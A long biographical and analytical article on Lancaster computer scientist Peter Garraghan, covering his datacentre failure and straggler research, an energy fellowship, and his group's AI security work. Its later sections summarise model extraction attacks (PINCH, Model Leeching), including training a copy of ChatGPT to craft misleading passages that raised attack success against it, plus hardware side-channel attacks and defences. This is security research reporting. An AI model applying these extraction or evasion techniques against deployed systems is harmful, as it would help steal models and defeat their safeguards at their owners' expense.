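# Peter Garraghan: Lancaster University computer scientist and founder of Mindgard

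## Education at Leeds and the first studies of cloud datacentres

Peter Garraghan is Professor in Distributed Systems at Lancaster University. He is also the founder and Chief Science Officer of Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems. According to his Lancaster University profile, he has published more than 80 research articles, and the BBC, Forbes and others have covered his AI security work. Before working on AI security, he measured what goes on inside large datacentres.

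A distributed system is a set of computers that work together over a network on shared tasks. A cloud datacentre is a very large distributed system, with thousands of servers in one place running programs for many customers at the same time. A customer submits work as a job made up of one or more tasks, each of which is a program running on a single server. Software called the scheduler picks a server for every task and can remove a task from its server when more urgent work arrives. Machine learning models, the subject of Garraghan's later research, are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the program does well on examples.

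### Leeds

Garraghan's Lancaster page lists only one qualification, a PhD in computer science from the University of Leeds. Jie Xu and Paul Townend supervised the thesis, which is dated July 2014. Ismael Solis Moreno, another doctoral researcher in the same group, was as important to the work as the supervisors. His own thesis dealt with the energy efficiency of cloud datacentres. The Leeds group's *Opportunities* page lists Garraghan, Solis Moreno and Townend among its past PhD students and Xu among its current supervisors.

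Neither the thesis nor Lancaster's profiles name a first degree or any post between the doctorate and Lancaster. An older Lancaster profile mentions industrial experience with large production systems but gives no employer or date. It also lists a June 2017 press item about datacentre research at Lancaster, so he arrived there at most about three years after his doctorate.

His first papers, from 2011, were about fault tolerance, specifically how to keep a service correct when it runs across several providers' clouds and some part of it returns wrong answers (a Byzantine fault). Research of this kind needs realistic figures for how often machines fail and how long repairs take, but few existed for clouds because companies kept their logs confidential.

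Garraghan's thesis, *Holistic Cloud Computing Environmental Quantification and Behavioural Analysis* (2014), centres on that shortage. He argued that cloud researchers were testing their ideas in simulations that used assumed values, or values from small experiments and older kinds of system. A method that worked well in such a simulation could therefore do little in a real datacentre. Several groups, for example, had proposed ways to cut the energy that failures waste, but none had measured how much energy that was in a working cloud.

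### Google's trace log

The data came from Google, which had published a trace log recording what every task and server in one of its datacentres did. *An Empirical Failure-Analysis of a Large-Scale Cloud Computing Environment* (Garraghan, Townend and Xu, 2014) reports that the log covers 12,532 servers over 29 days from 1 May 2011. In that time 930 users submitted about 650,000 jobs, containing 25.4 million tasks. The scheduler started tasks 47.4 million times, because a task that stopped early went back into the queue.

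The log records each task's submission, start and end times, and its processor and memory use every five minutes. It lists server capacities only as fractions of the largest machine's capacity and omits makes and models.

The size of the data alone made it hard to analyse. One table had more than 1.2 billion rows, and a simple query linking it to another table ran for over 160 hours on one machine. Garraghan used a cluster of 50 computers, which split each query into pieces and worked on them in parallel. This cut the time to about 15 minutes.

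### Types of user and task

In the first analysis, Garraghan sorted users into types by how many tasks they submitted per hour and how much processor capacity and memory they requested. He sorted tasks by average processor use, average memory use and length, measured in millions of instructions so that a task would not seem shorter on a faster server.

The sorting method was k-means clustering, which divides a set of points into k groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. Analysts often choose k by eye. Garraghan used a published test instead, which computes a score for each k from 1 to 10:

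f(k) = S(k) / (a(k) × S(k−1))

Here S(k) is the total spread of the points around their group centres, and a(k) is a weight that depends on k and the number of attributes. A low score means the extra group has reduced the spread by more than chance would. A value of k passes the test when the score is 0.85 or less.

It gave six types of user and three types of task. About 74% of tasks were small and short, 25% were medium-sized, and the remaining 1.4% were heavy, running nearly 170 times as long on average as the small ones. Submissions were also uneven, with 1% of users submitting more than half of all tasks. One type of user, making up fewer than 1% of the total, submitted about 2,500 tasks an hour per user. Another, making up 6%, asked for the most processor capacity but submitted fewer than five tasks an hour.

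Garraghan repeated the sorting for three individual days. The same three types of task appeared each time, but the number of user types changed. He concluded that forecasting a datacentre's load requires modelling the users as well as the tasks, which earlier studies had not done.

He then fitted a probability distribution to each attribute of each type, so that other researchers could generate realistic artificial workloads. Solis Moreno built these distributions into CloudSim, a widely used cloud simulator. The simulated shares of each type of user, task and server came within one percentage point of the real ones, which is a good fit. But the comparison used the same log that had supplied the distributions, so it didn't test how well they would describe another datacentre.

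### Wasted computing

A server's load is the sum of the loads of its tasks, adjusted for the server's size. Over four sample days, the average server used 25% to 45% of its processor capacity and around half of its memory.

Some of that work was wasted because tasks ended early. The log records three ways this can happen, which the thesis calls termination events: the scheduler evicts the task, the task's own software crashes, or the task is killed, for example because a user cancels it or another task it depends on is lost. The log showed no sign of tasks saving their progress, so Garraghan assumed that a terminated task starts again from the beginning. Waste is then all the work done on a task from first submission to final success, minus the work done in the last, successful run.

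The abstract gives the waste as 4-10% of all server computation. The server chapter gives slightly different figures, measured as shares of a server's capacity. There, wasted runs used 4.5 to 14.2% of processor capacity and 1.3 to 7.6% of memory, depending on the type of server. On the most common type, which made up 53% of the servers, processor use was 41.6% with the wasted runs and 35.1% without them. The waste was therefore about 6.5% of the processor's capacity, or about 16% of the work it did.

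These numbers need some care because they come from a single day, the second in the trace, which was also one of the two worst for terminations. In addition, the averages for useful work on day 2 match, to within 0.02 points, the averages another table gives for total use on day 14, in all seven cases that can be compared. The chapter does not explain the match. It may be a copying error in the day 14 table, in which case the waste figures stand. If the error is in the day 2 table, the waste figures measure the difference between two days.

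### Failures and energy

The failure analysis covers the whole month and is more reliable. The log contains 25.9 million terminations, of which 52% were crashes, 26% kills and 22% evictions. Only 3.26% of tasks crashed, so most crashes came from the same tasks failing repeatedly. Garraghan and colleagues found that the system resubmitted some tasks more than 40,000 times. Ten users accounted for 91% of the crashes.

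Servers dropped out of the cluster 8,954 times. Breakdowns and planned maintenance look the same in the log, and the study counts both as failures because both interrupt the tasks on the machine. This count probably overstates how often the hardware broke. Half of the servers that dropped out were back within about 17 minutes, whatever their type.

Converting lost work into lost energy took another layer of assumption, because Google had hidden the hardware. The thesis matches the three server platforms in the log to three commercial machines with similar relative capacities, taken from SPECpower 2008, a public benchmark that records how many watts a server draws at each tenth of its full load. The energy lost with a task is

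E = P(u) × t

where t is how long the task had run before it stopped, u is the processor load it caused, and P(u) is the power draw at that load, read off a straight line between the two nearest benchmark measurements.

Crashes accounted for over half of all terminations but only 13% of the wasted energy, since most came soon after the task had started. Server failures stopped only 59,583 tasks, less than 0.5% of the number that crashed, yet they caused 8% of the wasted energy because many of those tasks were important ones that had been running for a long time. The other 79% came from ordinary operation, when the scheduler stopped tasks to make room or users cancelled work. The journal version, *An Analysis of Failure-Related Energy Waste in a Large-Scale Cloud Environment* (2014), by Garraghan, Solis Moreno, Townend and one further author, reports the same 13% and 8%.

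Crashes and server failures together thus account for 21% of the energy spent on terminated tasks. The thesis abstract attributes only about 11% of the datacentre's energy waste to failures, and none of the results chapters derives that figure. The closest figure in them is 10.9%, the share of the energy lost to evictions that server failures caused. The abstract's figure may come from there, but the 21% has better support.

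Garraghan also expresses the two shares as percentages of the datacentre's total energy use, with 9.91% for crashes and 6.10% for server failures. Those conversions only work if terminated tasks consumed about three-quarters of the datacentre's energy, a surprisingly large share. It must be partly because every cancelled task counts entirely as waste, even if it had already given its user what they wanted. The measure in the server chapter covers only tasks that eventually finished, so the two sets of percentages cannot be compared directly.

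The log covers one company's machines in one month of 2011, so the findings may not all hold for other datacentres. Garraghan accepts this limit in his closing chapter, particularly for total energy use, numbers of users and kinds of application, and recommends running the same methods on other logs. The times between server failures followed a Weibull distribution, a standard curve in reliability engineering, as they had in earlier research on other large systems. But an earlier study had found that a small minority of servers caused 70% of failures, while in Google's log the ten worst servers caused only 7%. The methods and the general shape of the results probably apply more widely than the percentages.

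### Who did what

According to the statement of contributions at the start of his thesis, Garraghan extracted the data, devised the method and did the analysis for the 2013 paper on server use and the 2014 paper on failures. The measurements of wasted capacity and the failure counts are therefore his own work.

Garraghan and Solis Moreno worked together on the study of users and tasks, of which Solis Moreno is first author. They contributed equally to devising the method. For the journal version, Garraghan did the clustering and fitted the distributions, and Solis Moreno helped him compare single days with the whole month. Solis Moreno designed, built and tested the simulator.

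For the work on energy, Garraghan extracted the data and identified the failures, and Solis Moreno proposed the energy model. They shared the analysis of its results equally, so both deserve credit for the 13% and 8% figures. Townend and Xu "reviewed and improved" each paper, according to the statement. In his acknowledgements, Garraghan calls Solis Moreno a mentor and recalls the many late evenings they spent in front of whiteboards.

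## Research at Lancaster on slow tasks and energy use

Garraghan probably moved to Lancaster between 2016 and mid-2017. *An Approach for Modeling and Ranking Node-level Stragglers in Cloud Datacenters* (Ouyang, Garraghan and colleagues, 2016) gives a Leeds address for him, and by June 2017 Lancaster University (2017) described him as a Lecturer in Distributed Systems. He was still a lecturer in December 2020, when the university announced his largest research grant. A Lancaster University profile containing a notice from June 2024 lists him as a professor. None of the university's profiles dates the promotion or mentions a rank in between.

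### Stragglers

Garraghan's first research topic at Lancaster was stragglers, which he had already studied at Leeds. A straggler is a task that runs much longer than the others in the same job. It delays the whole job, because a job finishes only when its last task does. Larger jobs are more likely to be delayed. If each task independently has a 1% chance of being slow, the chance that all 100 tasks in a job run normally is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of such jobs are late. Under 10% of 10-task jobs would be late.

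The usual remedy is speculative execution. When a task runs past a fixed limit, commonly 50% longer than the average for its job, the system starts a second copy on another server and uses whichever result arrives first. But the system starts the copy only after the task is already late. The copy also takes up capacity that other tasks may need, and it is no faster if the original was slow because it had too much data to process.

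Ananthanarayanan, Ghodsi and colleagues studied small jobs at Facebook and Microsoft's Bing in *Effective Straggler Mitigation* (2013). Even with the best remedies of the time in use, stragglers ran eight times slower than the median task and lengthened the average job by 47%. Xue Ouyang, a doctoral researcher at Leeds who worked closely with Garraghan, later examined logs from several datacentres and reported in *Intelligent Straggler Mitigation in Massive-Scale Computing Systems* (2018) that speculative execution failed up to 71% of the time.

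### Finding stragglers early

Garraghan, Ouyang and colleagues (2015), in *Timely Long Tail Identification Through Agent Based Monitoring and Analytics*, tried to spot stragglers soon after the tasks started. They did this work at Leeds. Ouyang analysed the datacentre logs, and Garraghan ran the experiments.

The logs came from Google, whose trace log he had used in his thesis, and from an unnamed e-commerce company. A task counted as a straggler if it took 50% longer than the median for its job. Stragglers made up 6.5% of Google's tasks and delayed 38% of its jobs. At the e-commerce company, they made up 3.5% of tasks and delayed 49% of jobs.

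Jobs at the second company averaged about 1,400 tasks. If 3.5% of tasks were slow at random, almost every job of that size would contain a straggler, but half the jobs had none. Differences in job size may partly explain this, but stragglers probably also cluster in particular jobs, which the 1% example leaves out.

No small group of servers produced most of the stragglers. Garraghan and colleagues therefore ruled out slow machines as the main cause and inferred that it was data skew, where some tasks receive much more data than others. They didn't measure how much data each task in the logs had received. A year later, in *Reducing late-timing failure at scale*, Ouyang, Garraghan and colleagues (2016) reported a preliminary study of one datacentre where the main cause was instead tasks competing for the same resources at the same time.

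The detection method starts with past jobs. The researchers fitted a curve P(t) for the share of its work that a normal task has finished after time t. A task that takes 50% longer follows a lower curve, which serves as the limit:

S(t) = P(t / 1.5)

If a normal task is half done after 30 seconds, for example, a task that isn't half done after 45 seconds has fallen below the limit. A small program on each server checks every task once a second, starting five seconds into the task's run. It flags a task that is below the limit for three checks in a row and has made less than half the median progress of its sibling tasks.

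Garraghan tested the method on a cluster of 50 computers that other people at the university were using at the same time. He submitted about 40 jobs, all database queries. Each job had a 5% chance of including a query known to give some tasks too much data. The tests covered 410 tasks of the kind that combine partial results into a final answer, and 6.45% of them became stragglers. The method caught 98.71% of the stragglers, on average when they were 10.91% of the way through their work. It wrongly flagged 1.59% of tasks, and the monitoring program used only 0.2% of each server's processor.

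The detection rate is high, but it is based on only about 26 stragglers (6.45% of 410 tasks), so missing one more would have lowered it by nearly four percentage points. If the 1.59% false alarm rate is a share of the normal tasks, there were about six false alarms, or roughly one for every four real stragglers. All the deliberate stragglers were of one kind. The researchers also didn't start any second copies, so the experiment can't show how much time early detection would save.

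### A moving limit

Under the fixed limit, a task that runs 51% over the median counts as a straggler but one that runs 49% over does not, even though both delay their jobs by almost the same amount. The limit also does not account for how urgent a job is or whether the datacentre has spare capacity.

Ouyang, Garraghan and colleagues (2016), in *Straggler detection in parallel computing systems through dynamic threshold calculation*, proposed an algorithm that recalculates the limit for classifying a task as slow, using the job's deadline, the progress of its tasks and how busy the system is. On a busy system it makes fewer copies of slow tasks, because each copy takes capacity from other work. When servers are idle, copies take little capacity from other work, so the system can make them sooner.

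The researchers tested the moving limit in simulations that used data from a real cluster. Compared with a fixed limit, it created 58.62% fewer copies when the system was busy and, in the best case, cut response times by 17.86% when the system was idle.

Ouyang designed the method, while Garraghan helped improve the algorithm and choose its settings. David McKee, another Leeds researcher, helped set up the simulation. Ouyang later built the moving limit into YARN, a widely used program for sharing out a cluster's machines. Her complete system cut response times by up to 55% compared with YARN's standard method, but part of that gain came from avoiding weak servers and dividing data more evenly.

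### Pin the Tail

At Lancaster, Garraghan moved from catching stragglers to studying their causes. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a UK public research funder, gave him £120,000 for a project called "Pin the Tail". His partners were Microsoft, the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which runs national research facilities, and CIATEQ, a public research centre in Mexico. Lancaster University announced it as a two-year project to find the "perfect storm" of conditions that produces stragglers. It ran from September 2017 to November 2019.

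The grant probably grew out of his work with Ouyang. Lancaster submitted their paper *Straggler root-cause and impact analysis for massive-scale virtualized cloud datacenters* (2016) to the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, with a note that its findings had led to an EPSRC First Grant. Lancaster's claim in the note that the research was the first to study stragglers at scale goes too far, given the measurements from Facebook and Bing three years earlier.

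Two publications fit the project, although only one acknowledges what appears to be the project's grant. Lindsay, Gill and Garraghan's *PRISM* (2019) describes software that sets up a cluster, runs straggler experiments on it and collects the results, cutting the time this takes from hours to minutes. In their own tests, competition for resources, input size and limits in the scheduler's design all affected stragglers.

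The other, Gill, Ouyang and Garraghan's *Tails in the Cloud* (2020), is a survey of earlier research and carries the acknowledgement. It sorts the causes of stragglers into eight groups, including data skew, hardware and software faults, poor scheduling and heavy processor use. Many of these causes affect one another, and so do the remedies. For example, running a second copy of a task that has too much data increases competition for resources and can slow other tasks. The survey also found that 44% of the research used 100 machines or fewer and only 7% used more than 1,000, so much of it may not apply to large datacentres. The project originally aimed to identify one set of conditions that reliably produces stragglers, but the survey doesn't do this.

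According to Lancaster University, Garraghan and Dominic Lindsay, the first author of *PRISM*, won the Best Paper Award at JCC 2021, a cloud computing conference run by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The award entry doesn't name the paper, but the university's publication list has only one from that conference. That paper, *An Empirical Study of Inter-cluster Resource Orchestration within Federated Cloud Clusters*, by Lindsay, Gingfung Yeung, Yehia Elkhatib and Garraghan, is about sharing work between separate clusters.

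### The energy fellowship

The grant announced in December 2020 was a £1 million EPSRC fellowship on the energy use of large computing systems. Lancaster University dates the project from June 2021 to May 2026. Garraghan's partners were the telecoms company BT and, again, the STFC, according to Lancaster University's *New research fellowship aims to turn ICT sustainability on its head*.

His case for the project starts from the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more, cancelling some or all of the energy saving. If engineers halve the energy needed for each unit of computing, total energy use stays the same if people then do twice as much computing, and rises by half if they do three times as much.

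In *Reducing the Global ICT Footprint via Self-adaptive Large-scale ICT Systems*, the project summary from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, EPSRC's parent body), Garraghan points out that researchers have spent years making software, servers, networks and cooling more efficient while total energy use has kept growing. He blames the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to greater use. But efficiency and energy use can rise together without one causing the other, and he doesn't estimate how much of the growth came from efficiency. He told Lancaster University that even a perfectly efficient computer would not stop the rise, because of "greater demand and new technologies". New technologies would increase demand with or without a rebound. His practical conclusion holds either way, because efficiency alone won't reduce total energy use if demand grows faster than efficiency improves.

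He proposed setting the energy limit first and making the system work within it. The limit could come from an emissions target, a budget or the amount of wind and solar power available at the time. When power ran short, a datacentre would adjust its software, hardware and cooling together. The work involved studying how organisations make decisions about energy, modelling how the parts of a system contribute to its total energy use, and then building software to control all those parts.

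The target was to cut a system's energy use by 25-50% "with no software performance penalty". According to Lancaster University's announcement, however, running on less energy would temporarily change performance, and Garraghan considered this a necessary trade-off. Both could be true if better coordination normally provides the saving and performance drops only when power is scarce. But using less energy for the same performance is an efficiency gain, and by Garraghan's own argument, extra demand could cancel it, so the fixed limit is the more important part of the plan.

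No final result appears to be public. As of September 2025, UKRI's record gave only interim findings, with no figure for the overall saving to compare with the target. It also didn't mention any release of the operational and energy data that the project had promised to share. The main interim finding is that published estimates of computing's energy use and emissions rest on differing assumptions and methods, and that many trace back to the same few sources. This weakens the project's own starting point, since its summary gives no source for the claim that computing uses about 10% of the world's electricity.

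The record also lists talks to Nvidia, BT and the UK intelligence community. It says the research has influenced decisions about sustainability but gives no example.

The clearest measured saving from Garraghan's energy research is in network equipment. In *Energy-adaptive Network Switching via Intra-device Scaling*, Hodkin, Krug and Garraghan (2024) replaced one powerful network switch, a device that directs data between computers, with several smaller ones that work in parallel and can use less energy when traffic is light. In preliminary results, this design used 66.3% less energy than established designs, with little loss of performance. That saving is above the fellowship's target, but it covers only the network, not the servers or cooling. The work also may not have been part of the fellowship, since Matthew Hodkin had a separate studentship on the subject.

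Others have since tested a datacentre that responds to the power supply. Adshead's *National Grid, Nebius and Emerald hail datacentre power throttling* describes a five-day trial near London in December 2025, in which software from Emerald AI controlled 96 Nvidia graphics processors through more than 200 simulated electricity grid events. The trial suggests that the basic idea is practical, at least on a small scale, though Garraghan had no reported part in it.

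The most recent energy paper on his Lancaster University profile is *Novel Strategies for Data Centre Waste Heat Use*, written with Terenius and Richard Harper. The publisher accepted it in November 2022 and published it in March 2025.

### Machine learning systems

Garraghan had also begun to study the computers that run machine learning. These systems use a lot of energy and share some of the problems he had found in cloud datacentres. Developers usually train large models on graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once. One training job may not use a processor's full capacity, but two jobs on the same processor can slow each other down.

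Horus, first published in 2020, is a scheduler for this problem. It predicts how training jobs will use a graphics processor and takes the likely interference into account when deciding which jobs should share one. Yeung was the first author, and Damian Borowiec, Renyu Yang, Adrian Friday, Harper and Garraghan were co-authors.

Borowiec then led two projects on auto-tuning, which searches for the fastest way to run a machine learning model on given hardware. The same calculation can be programmed in many ways, for example by changing the order of its steps or the size of the blocks of data it handles. These versions give the same result, but their speed can differ greatly from one chip to another. An auto-tuning program such as TVM generates many versions, times some of them on the hardware and uses the results to choose what to try next. This testing takes time and energy before the model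 does any useful work.

Trimmer (2022) aims to make the search cheaper in cloud datacentres, and DOPpler (2023) runs the timing tests in parallel. Borowiec wrote both papers with Yeung, Friday, Harper and Garraghan. Running tests in parallel shortens the wait but may not save energy, because the computer may still do the same number of tests.

UKRI lists Trimmer, DOPpler and the 2022 version of Horus among the fellowship's publications, and its interim findings mention tuning with TVM to make machine learning more energy-efficient. These projects improve individual parts of a system, which Garraghan had argued would not be enough on its own. But the work gave his group detailed knowledge of how models run on hardware, and auto-tuning later became part of its security research.

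## Research on attacks against AI models, and advice to government

PINCH, from April 2022, is the first project on attacks against AI models in Lancaster University's list of Garraghan's projects. He was then ten months into his energy fellowship, and his group was still publishing on auto-tuning. His research on attacks drew on this earlier work, because some attacks monitor the hardware that a model runs on. PINCH is also closely related to PRISM, his software for automating straggler experiments.

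Mindgard says it is built on ten years of AI security research. As of December 2026, Garraghan's listed work on attacks against AI models goes back less than five years, and in December 2016 he was publishing on stragglers. Neeraj Suri, a Lancaster colleague who co-wrote *PINCH* (Hackett, Trawicki and colleagues, 2022) and listed Mindgard as a second affiliation, might have done the earlier research. But *PINCH* describes twelve earlier studies as related work, and neither Suri nor Garraghan wrote any of them. The claim may count the two men's older research on reliable computing, but there is little support for ten years of research on attacks against AI.

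### How model extraction works

Many companies sell access to a model over the internet. Customers can send it inputs and get answers back, but they don't receive the model itself. In model extraction, an attacker uses this access to build a copy by training a second model on the first model's answers to many inputs. The attacker then compares the two models on new inputs.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, write the training step as a search for the model f that makes this sum as small as possible:

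Σ L(f(xᵢ), T(xᵢ))

Here T(xᵢ) is the target model's answer to input xᵢ, f(xᵢ) is the copy's answer, and L measures the difference between them.

The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a good copy repeats the target's mistakes. Researchers therefore measure both accuracy (how often the copy is right) and fidelity (how often it agrees with the target). Two models that each get 75% of questions right might agree on only half of them if they get different questions wrong.

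In some extraction attacks, the attacker monitors the computer running the model rather than the model's answers. The timing of calculations and memory traffic can reveal the model's architecture, meaning the types of layers it contains and how they are connected. These attacks need closer access, such as a program running on the same machine.

### PINCH

Earlier studies had usually tested one attack on a few models, which made their results hard to compare. Hackett and colleagues wrote software that could run different attacks on many models and types of hardware. They trained 21 image-recognition architectures on four image datasets, which gave 92 target models, and ran three published extraction attacks against these models.

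KnockOffNets, the attack that copies a model from its answers, worked well only on simple tasks. The same architecture, DenseNet161, was the easiest to copy on all three of the main datasets:

| Pictures | Questions asked | Best fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 10,000 | 0.95 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 50,000 | 0.52 |
| Larger photographs, 1,000 classes | 80,000 | 0.29 |

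The number of classes explains only part of the gap. When the researchers reduced the number of classes for the larger photographs from 1,000 to 10, fidelity rose from 0.29 to 0.41, still far below the result for digits.

Newer architectures were harder to copy. Fidelity for a vision transformer, a design that has since become common, never rose above 0.18. Hackett and colleagues suggest that complex architectures deter attackers because copying them takes so much effort. But the attack starts with an untrained model of the same architecture, and large models need a lot of training data. The copies may have failed for lack of data. If so, an attacker who started with a trained model could do better. The test conditions otherwise favored the attacker, who knew the target's architecture and had some of its training data.

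The success of attacks that monitor hardware depended heavily on the equipment. DeepSniffer, which infers a model's architecture from activity on a graphics processor, reached a fidelity of 0.78 on its best target. It did badly on newer architectures because they contain operations that were not in its training data. It also failed on every model run in TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library that produces extra activity on the processor. DeepRecon monitors the main processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. It identified the right family of architectures 84% of the time on one processor and 32% on another.

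Even an imperfect copy could help an attacker. Hackett and colleagues copied two small models, one that recognised digits and one that recognised ten celebrities' faces. They used the copies to produce rough images of what the original models had learned, including the shape of a face and the position of its eyes and mouth. The face model had only four layers, so the result is weak evidence about commercial face recognition.

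### Model Leeching

In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues applied extraction to a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and can write its own. Their target was ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. They presented the work in October 2023 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security.

The task was reading comprehension. The researchers used SQuAD, a public dataset of about 100,000 questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. They collected 83,335 usable answers from ChatGPT in 48 hours for $50. They trained copies on 76,130 of these and kept 7,205 for testing. Unlike the copies in PINCH, these started from small language models that already had general training.

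The best copy was more than 100 times smaller than ChatGPT and matched its answers exactly 73% of the time. Measured against SQuAD's own answers, the copy scored 75% and ChatGPT scored 74%.

The 73% overstates how much the attack copied. Birch and colleagues also trained the same small models directly on SQuAD's answers, without using ChatGPT. The copies' exact-match similarity to ChatGPT was at most 10.49% higher than that of these baselines. Even without the attack, the best model would have matched ChatGPT on more than 60% of the questions, probably because both often found the right answer. The copy could also only find answers in a passage, not hold a conversation or write a program.

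The researchers then tested misleading passages on the copy, where OpenAI could not see them, and used the most successful ones to attack ChatGPT. This raised the attack's success rate by 11%, from a starting point of 26%. The increase is probably in percentage points, which would make the new rate about 37%.

Lancaster University's *AI researchers expose critical vulnerabilities within major LLMs* (2023) warned that attackers could use such weaknesses to reveal confidential information or bypass guardrails, but the reported experiments covered only wrong answers to reading questions. Garraghan told the university that the findings were "scientifically fascinating, but extremely worrying". He was concerned that weaknesses could carry over between closed models and the public ones that much of industry relies on.

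### What later research makes of the threat

Later surveys have treated extraction as serious. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a critical threat to commercial language models and cite Model Leeching as an example of how little computing it needs. Although an attacker can copy some of what a model with billions of parameters does, they conclude that nobody can yet practically recover all of those parameters, which are the numbers the model learns in training.

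*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), by the same team, Zhao, Li and colleagues, calls extraction a systemic threat to businesses that sell access to models and describes the available defences as fragmented. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) lists Model Leeching as a significant concern because it makes copying a model and then attacking it look easy.

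Extraction has also worked on much newer models, at least for single skills. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied the ability to grade other models' answers. Their targets included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The copies were up to 87% accurate at choosing between two answers and up to 73.3% accurate at scoring a single answer.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared Model Leeching with five other attacks under matched conditions. The target model had 70 billion parameters, the copies had 8 billion, and each attack could use up to 1,000 queries. The attacks ranked differently depending on the measure, and the ten defences tested worked better against some attacks than others. Kaixiang Zhao and Yushun Dong worked on this comparison and on both of the team's surveys, so the three papers are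 not independent assessments.

### Auto-tuning as a defence

PINCH had shown that DeepSniffer worked poorly when a model's software behaved in unfamiliar ways. In *Compilation as a Defense* (2023), Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues tried to produce that effect deliberately.

A graphics processor runs a model as a series of small programs, roughly one for each operation. Most developers get these programs from the same few libraries, so each type of operation leaves a recognisable pattern of reads and writes in memory. DeepSniffer is trained to identify these patterns. Auto-tuning replaces the standard programs with new ones, which changes the patterns and causes DeepSniffer to make more mistakes.

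The researchers used TVM to tune four models, testing up to 500 candidate programs at a time. For YoloV4, a model that finds objects in pictures, DeepSniffer's fidelity fell 43%, from 0.222 to 0.126. For DenseNet121, an image classifier, it fell 40%, from 0.168 to 0.101.

But DeepSniffer was doing badly even before the tuning, although it had scored above 0.7 on its best targets in PINCH. The new tests used a different graphics processor and ran every model through TVM from the start, and either change could explain the low starting scores. So the experiment can't show how well auto-tuning would protect a model from an attack that was working. Trawicki and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who retrained DeepSniffer on auto-tuned models, an obvious response.

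The tests took 83 hours of graphics processor time in total. That is a lot of time to spend on protection alone, but auto-tuning also makes a model faster, so some owners would do it anyway. Trawicki and colleagues suggest saving time by tuning the most revealing operations first. Reducing the computing time that auto-tuning needs, which is the aim of Trimmer, would also help. Garraghan is the only author that Trimmer and DOPpler share with the security paper, so he probably brought the idea from one project to the other.

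### The Secure AI Laboratory

Garraghan heads the Secure AI Laboratory (SEAL) at Lancaster. Its co-director is Zhengxin Yu, a lecturer who co-wrote the PINCH paper. The lab's *Our Team* page lists former members from as far back as 2019, including Gill, Yeung and Borowiec, who worked with Garraghan on stragglers, scheduling and auto-tuning. The lab therefore seems to continue his existing research group under a new name. Some current members still work on energy, including Hodkin, who led the research on network switches.

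The laboratory and the company share staff. Lewis Birch, first author of the Model Leeching paper, is a doctoral student at Lancaster and a founding engineer at Mindgard. William Hackett, first author of the PINCH paper, is also a doctoral student and Mindgard's founding machine learning engineer. SEAL Lab credits both with helping to report security flaws to Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Hackett and others in the group also published a 2025 study of weaknesses in guardrail products, which filter the inputs and outputs of language models.

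Having students at both Lancaster and Mindgard can bring research to customers quickly. It also gives the company an interest in the results, since evidence that AI systems are easy to attack helps it sell security testing.

### The study for DSIT

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned Mindgard to review the available advice on protecting AI systems from cyber attacks. Garraghan reported the results in *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* in February 2024.

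He searched for material published between January 2020 and 12 January 2024, plus a few older research papers. He chose 67 publications: 30 academic papers, 18 government documents, 14 from technology companies, four from cross-sector groups and one news article. He left out documents from standards bodies because many were unfinished or behind paywalls. Because there were thousands of academic papers to choose from, he relied partly on his own judgement of which mattered, and he acknowledges that he may have missed some recommendations.

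The publications yielded 45 separate recommendations. Twenty-seven are technical, such as removing corrupted training data, limiting how many questions a user can ask a model, and checking that nobody has altered a model's files. The other 18 are organisational, such as training staff, controlling access and checking suppliers.

Garraghan mainly argues that AI is "still ultimately software and data operating within computer hardware", and that much ordinary security practice therefore applies to it. He criticises other authors for treating AI security as a separate activity. He accepts that some attacks on AI use new methods and need new defences, but thinks security professionals will find many of the problems familiar.

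He also looked for evidence that the recommendations work. He found 23 reported incidents or demonstrations involving AI systems in real use. Fewer than 30% (at most six) were actual incidents, and the rest were demonstrations, mostly by researchers. Only 7% of the reports described a tested remedy, and 40% included no recommended remedy. The study lists only two cases in which someone tested a remedy on a working system. Two out of 23 is 9%, so the percentages are probably based on a slightly larger number of reports.

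Most technical recommendations therefore rested on laboratory experiments or expert opinion. The number of organisations making a recommendation was weak evidence for it, because the major frameworks often drew on the same sources and cited one another. Garraghan also complained that the frameworks listed measures without instructions for carrying them out. For model extraction, for example, two frameworks referred readers to at least 16 general controls. He argued that some of these could not work, such as encrypting a model's output, which doesn't help if users have to be able to read it.

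Both incidents he describes at length were frauds. In China, criminals used photographs they had bought and fake video to get past a face recognition system, and stole $77 million through false tax invoices. In California, a man used forged driving licences to get past an automated identity check and filed 180 false unemployment claims, from which he withdrew at least $3.4 million. Neither fraud involved copying a model, the attack Garraghan's group had studied most.

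Garraghan was running Mindgard at the time, and the title page lists him as its chief executive and chief technology officer. The study's 45 recommendations include AI security testing, which Mindgard sold, and red teaming. He had good independent support for both recommendations, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the G7 group of governments had already made them. The study also predicts that organisations will buy more AI security products. His evidence for model obfuscation, which means disguising how a model runs, is weaker. He describes it as potentially "particularly effective" and cites his group's auto-tuning paper, whose results were preliminary.

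### The code of practice and a second review

On 15 May 2024, DSIT published *Research on the cyber security of AI*, a collection intended to support the UK government's policy work and a public consultation that ran until July. DSIT's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* proposed a voluntary code of practice that would set basic security requirements for all AI technologies and later form the basis of a global standard.

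The consultation drew 123 responses. According to DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, 80% of respondents supported the plan, and each of the code's 12 proposed principles had the support of at least 83%. The government published the code in January 2025, when DSIT (2025) said it would work with the NCSC on the global standard through the European Telecommunications Standards Institute.

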